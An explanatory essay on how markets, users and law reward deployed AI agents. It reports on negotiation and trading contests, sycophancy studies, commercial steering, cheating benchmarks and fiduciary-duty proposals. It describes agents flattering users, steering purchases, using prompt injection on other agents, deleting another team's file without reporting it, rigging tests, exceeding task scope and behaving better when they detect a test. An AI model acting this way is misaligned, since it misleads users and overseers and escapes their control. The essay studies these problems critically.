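GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. It lost the least money because it spent little, including just $65 per business on advertising. No agent had a bet worth making, so this contest didn't reward gambling as short contests often do. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor without an advantage should stake nothing. An owner who cared only about money should be happiest with Astra, but one who wanted to find out whether anyone would buy the product learned more from Fable 5.2, whose five businesses made 11 sales between them. The 77-hour contest was too short to tell whether those customers would have led to a profit later.

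### Sixty-nine people and their negotiators

In these business contests, the agents' owner could judge the result by the bank balance. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that worked for individuals with their own tastes, and checked whether those people could tell a good agent from a worse one.

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about which belongings they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking their owners for approval. The employees later met and handed over the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

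Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The participants didn't know this. Because chance decided who got which model, differences in results are much easier to attribute to the model than in the comparison between vending-machine agents.

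The stronger model did better for its users:

- People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.
- Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average when it acted for the seller, and paid $2.45 less when it acted for the buyer. The median price was $12.
- When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus.

The gap could be large. With the same buyer and seller in both markets, a broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

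The price estimates come from deals that went through, and the models also influenced which deals did. Some of the gap may therefore reflect Opus being better at spotting good opportunities rather than at haggling, as Anthropic points out, but its users gained either way.

### People who did not notice

Afterwards, the participants rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People with Opus agents were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

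Anthropic also showed people what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That difference is not statistically significant, but the sample was small. Even if 70% of all users preferred the stronger agent's work, a sample of 28 would fail to show a significant preference about half the time. Some people may also have cared more about which items they got than about the price.

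The stakes were small too. In the real market, each person took part in 5.4 deals on average, so a weaker agent would have cost them around $14 in total, or about $2.50 a deal. Few people would notice that over a week of second-hand trading. But $2.50 was 13% of the average price, which would be a lot for a household that bought everything through an agent.

These users could compare four versions of the same week, whereas most customers will hire one agent and see one result. If users can't tell that a better agent would have saved them 13%, they have no reason to pay for it, and selection by choice barely rewards it. Selection by wealth still works, since the people with better agents end up with more money. Users who see only one result would also have trouble detecting an agent that was able to haggle well but took a small commission from the other side.

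Agents also failed their owners in smaller ways. After an interview of under ten minutes, one agent guessed its owner's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard without knowing he already had the same one. Another agent spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls for itself, but this was loyal, because its owner had told it to choose itself a gift for under $5.

### Warm bargainers

Instructions on how to bargain mattered little in Project Deal. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less either. Anthropic notes that this is hard to reconcile with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents negotiated.

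A much larger contest also linked agents' manner to their results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, led from MIT, invited people around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents, which were friendly, expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value when they reached a deal.

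Whether warmth or dominance earns more depends on how often dominance prevents a deal. Suppose each negotiation divides £100 between two agents. A warm agent gets £45 per deal and reaches a deal 90% of the time, so it averages £40.50 per negotiation. A dominant agent gets £60 per deal but reaches one only 60% of the time, so it averages £36. If it reached a deal 70% of the time, it would average £42 and earn more than the warm agent.

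A warm agent can still be dishonest. Some contestants also used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the other agent in an ordinary message, for instance to make it reveal the lowest price it would take. The study is still some evidence against the assumption that competition between agents must favour the coldest ones. But it mainly compares prompts that different people wrote, and those who wrote warm prompts may have been better at writing prompts generally.

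### Buyers that take the first offer

How sellers behave depends partly on what buyers reward. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes an artificial market in which customers' agents search for a business such as a restaurant, ask for offers and pay for one. With good search results, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But every model tested had a severe bias towards the first offer it received, which gave businesses an advantage for responding quickly that was 10 to 30 times as large as the advantage for quality.

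In such a market, a builder's agent that takes a minute to check whether the builder is free on Tuesday loses the job to one that says yes at once. If businesses keep whichever agents win the most work, careful ones will disappear, even though no customer wanted that. The buyer's agent is at fault, because it fails the buyer without gaining anything. In principle, the problem is easy to fix, for example by making the agent wait for several offers and then shuffle their order.

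The researchers also included dishonest sellers, which used fake credentials, false claims of popularity and hidden instructions. Some models, such as GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulators when the instructions were strong enough, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. These models are now well out of date, but dishonest sellers should still benefit from any trick that works on a common buyer model, because it works on every copy of that model.

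### Seventeen days of trading

Live trading seems to offer the purest test of skill, since the market rather than a judge determines the score. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won, gaining about 22%. DeepSeek's model more than doubled its money at one point but finished with a gain of about 5%. The other four lost roughly 30% to 63%.

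The agents could trade with borrowed money, which makes these figures very hard to interpret. An agent that borrows enough to hold ten times its own money in a cryptocurrency gains 22% when the price moves 2.2% in its favour, and cryptocurrencies often move that much in a day. One well-timed bet could therefore account for the winner's entire lead.

Even an excellent trader needs far longer than 17 days to prove itself. A trader whose average yearly profit equals the typical swing in its yearly results has a better record than most professional funds, but after 17 days it would still have about a 41% chance of having lost money. Its average profit would take around four years to reach two standard errors above zero. An investor who moved money to the winner of a 17-day contest would mostly be selecting for luck and appetite for risk, as with the gamblers who top a five-round ranking.

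Instead of waiting four years, the organisers could run 100 copies of each model, each with a small account, and measure how much their results differ. That would reveal a model that bets wildly, but it wouldn't remove all the luck, because the copies would trade on the same days and might all bet on a rising market. The organisers would also have to repeat the contest in weeks when prices fell.

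## What users, companies and the law reward in deployed AI

People mostly keep using an assistant they like, and companies keep one that makes money or gets work done. Few customers choose an AI agent for its trading profits. Several parties may influence the same product. Suppose a travel company rents a model from an AI developer and offers its customers a free booking assistant. The developer charges for every token, the travel company (the deployer) earns commissions on bookings, and the customer wants a good hotel at a fair price. The table shows how undetected bad behaviour affects each of them.

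| Behaviour | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | Earns more from heavier use | Gets more return visits | Enjoys it but gets worse advice |
| Steering the user to a partner's hotel | Gains only if it shares the commission | Earns the commission | Pays more |
| Faking the result of a task | Has a product that looks more capable | Pays for work that nobody did | Relies on work that nobody did |

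The deployer loses money when an agent fakes work, so it has its own reason to look for faked work. It has no such reason to look for cases where the agent steers users toward choices that earn the deployer a commission. When an agent flatters users, even the users may not object.

### People return to assistants that agree with them

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with its users or praises them more than they deserve. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected posts where other forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so the rate may be different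 today.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People whose AI took their side became about 25% more convinced that they were right, measured on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

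Across the experiments, people also rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and trusted the assistant 6% to 9% more. Their stated likelihood of coming back was 13% higher. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive, so a warning label probably wouldn't help much.

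These were stated intentions, and some people may just have disliked the alternative, an AI that criticised the user. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also included a neutral AI. In that study, 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants, without labels, and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance, because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In a separate test, users didn't find its practical advice significantly better or worse than the neutral assistant's.

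Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the agreeable AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, since a random user of the agreeable AI would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56% of the time. Users of the agreeable AI didn't spend less time with other people.

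In another study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people didn't blame the other person in a conflict more after one conversation with an agreeable AI than after one with a neutral AI. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral AI may flatter people slightly too.

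Whether a sycophantic assistant is disloyal depends on what its user would want if fully informed. People surveyed by Ibrahim and colleagues wanted practical information from an AI as much as from a friend, but they valued comfort and praise much more from friends. Yet most people in the choice experiment, a separate group, picked the agreeable assistant. People can reasonably want comfort, though. Someone who has just lost a job may not want a list of their errors that evening. A better test would tell users how agreeable assistants affect people before letting them choose.

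Even a weak preference can strongly affect which assistants survive. If an honest assistant keeps 90% of its users each month and a flattering one keeps 91%, after two years the flattering one will have kept about 30% more of its original users than the honest one. But 45% of people in the choice experiment preferred one of the other styles, which is enough demand to support a less agreeable product. If a developer trains a single model on majority votes, everyone gets the flattering version and the developer won't see that demand.

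### A model that flattered too much

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had, and it began to praise almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. Fast Feed's *Beyond sycophancy* reports that the model had agreed with users even when their views were dangerous.

OpenAI explained the following month that, among other changes, it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. This had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the users in a trial seemed to like it.

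The case shows that selection by choice can both promote flattery and correct it. User approval helped to produce the flattery and then helped the flattering model pass the final test. The correction came after people publicly shared absurd examples. Because OpenAI controlled the weights, it could correct the model for every user at once, without customers having to leave one by one.

The flattery was also unusually easy to spot. If the update had made GPT-4o only slightly more agreeable, it would have pleased the same users in the trial without producing embarrassing screenshots. Esben Kran, an AI safety researcher, worries that developers will now hide manipulation more carefully. They could also cause the same problem through carelessness, by removing only the flattery that people notice and complain about.

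### Who pays for the recommendation

Companies that offer free assistants need a way to fund them. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT, and said that it would label them and that they wouldn't affect the answers. Keeping adverts separate from answers removes the most direct reason to steer users. But a company that sells adverts still earns more when people spend longer with the assistant, and the sycophancy experiments suggest that agreeing with users can keep them there longer.

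Shopping agents have a more direct conflict of interest. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon combined it with other features in an assistant called Alexa for Shopping, which uses people's shopping history to recommend products. Amazon can learn from purchases made on its competitors' websites, and it could favour its own goods or its advertisers'. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its products against others. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe this incentive but don't present evidence that the agent acts on it.

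There is some evidence that models favour the companies that make them. *DarkBench* (Kran, 2025) tested models from five developers with 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative behaviour, including bias towards the developer's own brand, and found that some models favoured their developers' products. The test measures what models write, so it doesn't show whether developers planned this bias. A model could learn to favour its maker from publicity in its training data.

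A user can shop with an agent other than the shop's own, but only if the shop allows it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected that the agent accessed its site without permission and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same access.

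Amazon has legitimate reasons to want to know which visitors are machines, and Perplexity has commercial interests too. But if platforms can exclude any agent they like, their own agents will win customers without having to be more loyal. Suppose an independent agent would save its user £15 on a £100 order by comparing five shops. If the two largest shops block it, it may save only £3, and the user may reasonably switch to a shop's own agent, which is faster but saves nothing. The independent agent would then lose to a less loyal one even though its users could judge both well.

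### Do companies reward agents that don't cheat?

Companies that use agents for their own work should care more about cheating than people who want encouragement. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they cheat at ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. Some of the results were:

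| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

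Two developers with many business customers have the lowest rates, but this doesn't show that business customers have rewarded honest agents. The tracker has no data on sales or prices, and it opened too recently to have influenced earlier purchases. Other explanations are at least as plausible. A more capable model can often finish a task properly where a weaker one would need a shortcut. Some models may recognise a test and behave better, as Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine benchmark. Developers also use their own agents to write software, so faked results waste their time even if no customer complains.

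Cheating rates can also change quickly within one company. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Differences in training, or in size and price, seem more likely to explain most of these gaps than the companies' customers or reputations, which can't have changed that much between models. Customers' complaints might still have prompted the improvements. To test whether its scores affect what companies buy, Gray Swan could show them to a random half of a group of companies about to choose a model, then compare what the two halves buy.

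How much a company should pay for an honest agent depends on how much cheating costs it. Suppose a faked result costs £50 to put right, and the company's tasks tempt agents to cheat as often as Gray Swan's do. Using Fable 5.2 instead of Grok 4.7 would then save an average of £23.40 per task. But if the company traces only one faked result in ten back to the agent, it will value that saving at £2.34, and may choose Grok 4.7 if it is £3 cheaper per task.

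People seem to report the faults that are easiest to see. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents, collected from public posts and sorted by a language model. About 17% concern destructive actions, such as deleting things, and only 6% concern reward hacking, which is cheating on a task, for example by rigging a test. This may be because a user notices a missing folder immediately but may never notice a rigged test. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

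### Honest in one place and not in another

The companies rank differently on another test. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on cheating in its tests of hacking skills. It counted an agent as cheating if the agent broke the rules or went beyond the task, for example by attacking a system outside the exercise. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. The institute's automated monitor probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

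These were older models, so OpenAI's may have improved since. GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% of these runs, but it was the model with no reported misconduct in Andon Labs' vending-machine tests. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers when it ran a vending machine but rarely cheats on Gray Swan's tasks. Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, and it cheats in about half of Gray Swan's runs. A buyer therefore can't infer how an agent treats its principal from how it treats outsiders, or the reverse.

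An agent may also behave worse when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

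Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen a cheat that was accepted cheated 70% of the time on a new task with no examples, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A company that rejects dishonest work may still fail to select for honesty if it leaves that work in a shared folder, where other agents can learn the cheat. It would do better to remove the cheat from the record. It should also test agents in the teams they will work in, since Vaid found that agents that rarely cheat alone can cheat most of the time in a group.

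### What a duty of loyalty would require

A company that profits from steering won't stop because its customers would object if they knew. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to treat the developers and deployers of consumer agents as fiduciaries, with the same duty to users that lawyers owe their clients. They propose four main obligations:

- Companies must disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence an agent's choices.
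- They must not let the agent steer users to their own or their partners' products in ways that seriously harm the users' interests.
- They may use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- For some high-stakes actions, such as large financial decisions, they must get the user's explicit approval first.

The duty would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf, and it would start in fields such as health care and finance. In the travel example, the assistant works for both the travel company and the customer, but the duty would require it to put the customer's interests first while choosing their hotel.

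Existing American law probably doesn't create such a duty. Courts treat software as a tool of the person using it, and the common law of agency requires the principal to have direct control over the agent, which a customer doesn't have over an AI developer. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but in the cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues review, it mainly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would register agent providers and forbid agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense. As of August, it was still a discussion draft.

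Requiring only disclosure would be much easier to enact, but users would have the difficult task of working out whether commissions had influenced the advice. A customer who reads that the assistant "may receive commissions" still can't see the cheaper hotel it passed over.

### How liability would change what pays

Suppose the booking assistant sends a customer to a £120 hotel that pays a £12 commission, when an equally good one costs £100 and pays nothing. If one customer in a hundred notices and gets £20 back, the travel company pays out 20p per booking on average and keeps £11.80 of the commission. Even fewer would sue over £20. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because this kind of harm is small for each customer and invisible to them.

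A regulator can add the cases together. After a million such bookings, the company has earned £12 million. If a regulator has a 25% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed £48 million to make steering unprofitable. If good records raise that chance to 80%, a penalty of just over £15 million is enough. Records of the options an agent considered would therefore help more here than in the repair-shop experiments, because a regulator can interpret them even if customers can't.

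Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work as well for AI agents as for people, because agents act very fast, in huge numbers, and for reasons nobody can fully interpret. But a regulator can detect steering without understanding those reasons. It can give the assistant thousands of test bookings, change only which hotel pays commission, and count how often the recommendation changes. This works unless the assistant can recognise the test bookings.

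Liability also has to fall on whoever can fix the problem. If the travel company wrote "prefer our partner hotels" into the prompt, the travel company should pay. If the model learned the bias in training, only its developer can remove it. When a developer has published the weights and thousands of companies run modified copies, a court may be able to hold only the company that deployed the agent liable.

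Genasci Smith and colleagues also recommend digital credentials that would prove which company runs an agent and what its user has authorised. These would let a bank refuse a transfer that the user never approved. They wouldn't stop an agent from steering its user to a partner hotel, because the hotel has no reason to turn down the booking.

### Objections to a legal duty

Company directors also have duties to their shareholders, who may profit from steering that the law would forbid. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this objection in 2019 to a similar proposal for social media companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that doctors and financial firms already manage both kinds of duty. They do, but a fiduciary duty didn't prevent widespread misconduct among American investment advisers.

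A strict ban could also remove products that informed users would choose. Someone who spends £200 a year through a free shopping agent that steers them into paying 5% too much loses £10 a year, while a loyal agent at £10 a month would cost them £120. Someone who spends £20,000 a year would lose £1,000 through the free agent, so they should pay for the loyal one. The proposal partly allows for this by forbidding only steering that seriously harms users, but courts would have to decide what counts as serious.

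A duty to users doesn't protect anyone else. An agent that invents a rival quote to get its user a cheaper sofa has no conflict of interest, and stronger loyalty rules might encourage the lie. Suppliers need the protection of ordinary laws against fraud and price-fixing, with someone liable when an agent breaks them.

Flattery may be the hardest case for the proposal because it involves no commission or hidden partner, and users keep returning for it. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes independent audits and public disclosure of sycophancy, and notes that the attorneys general of 44 states have pressed AI companies over chatbots' harm to children and teenagers. Cheng and colleagues also want audits before release. But if users prefer flattery, publishing sycophancy scores could lead them to the most sycophantic assistants. An audit would change developers' incentives only if a bad result delayed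 the release or cost them money.
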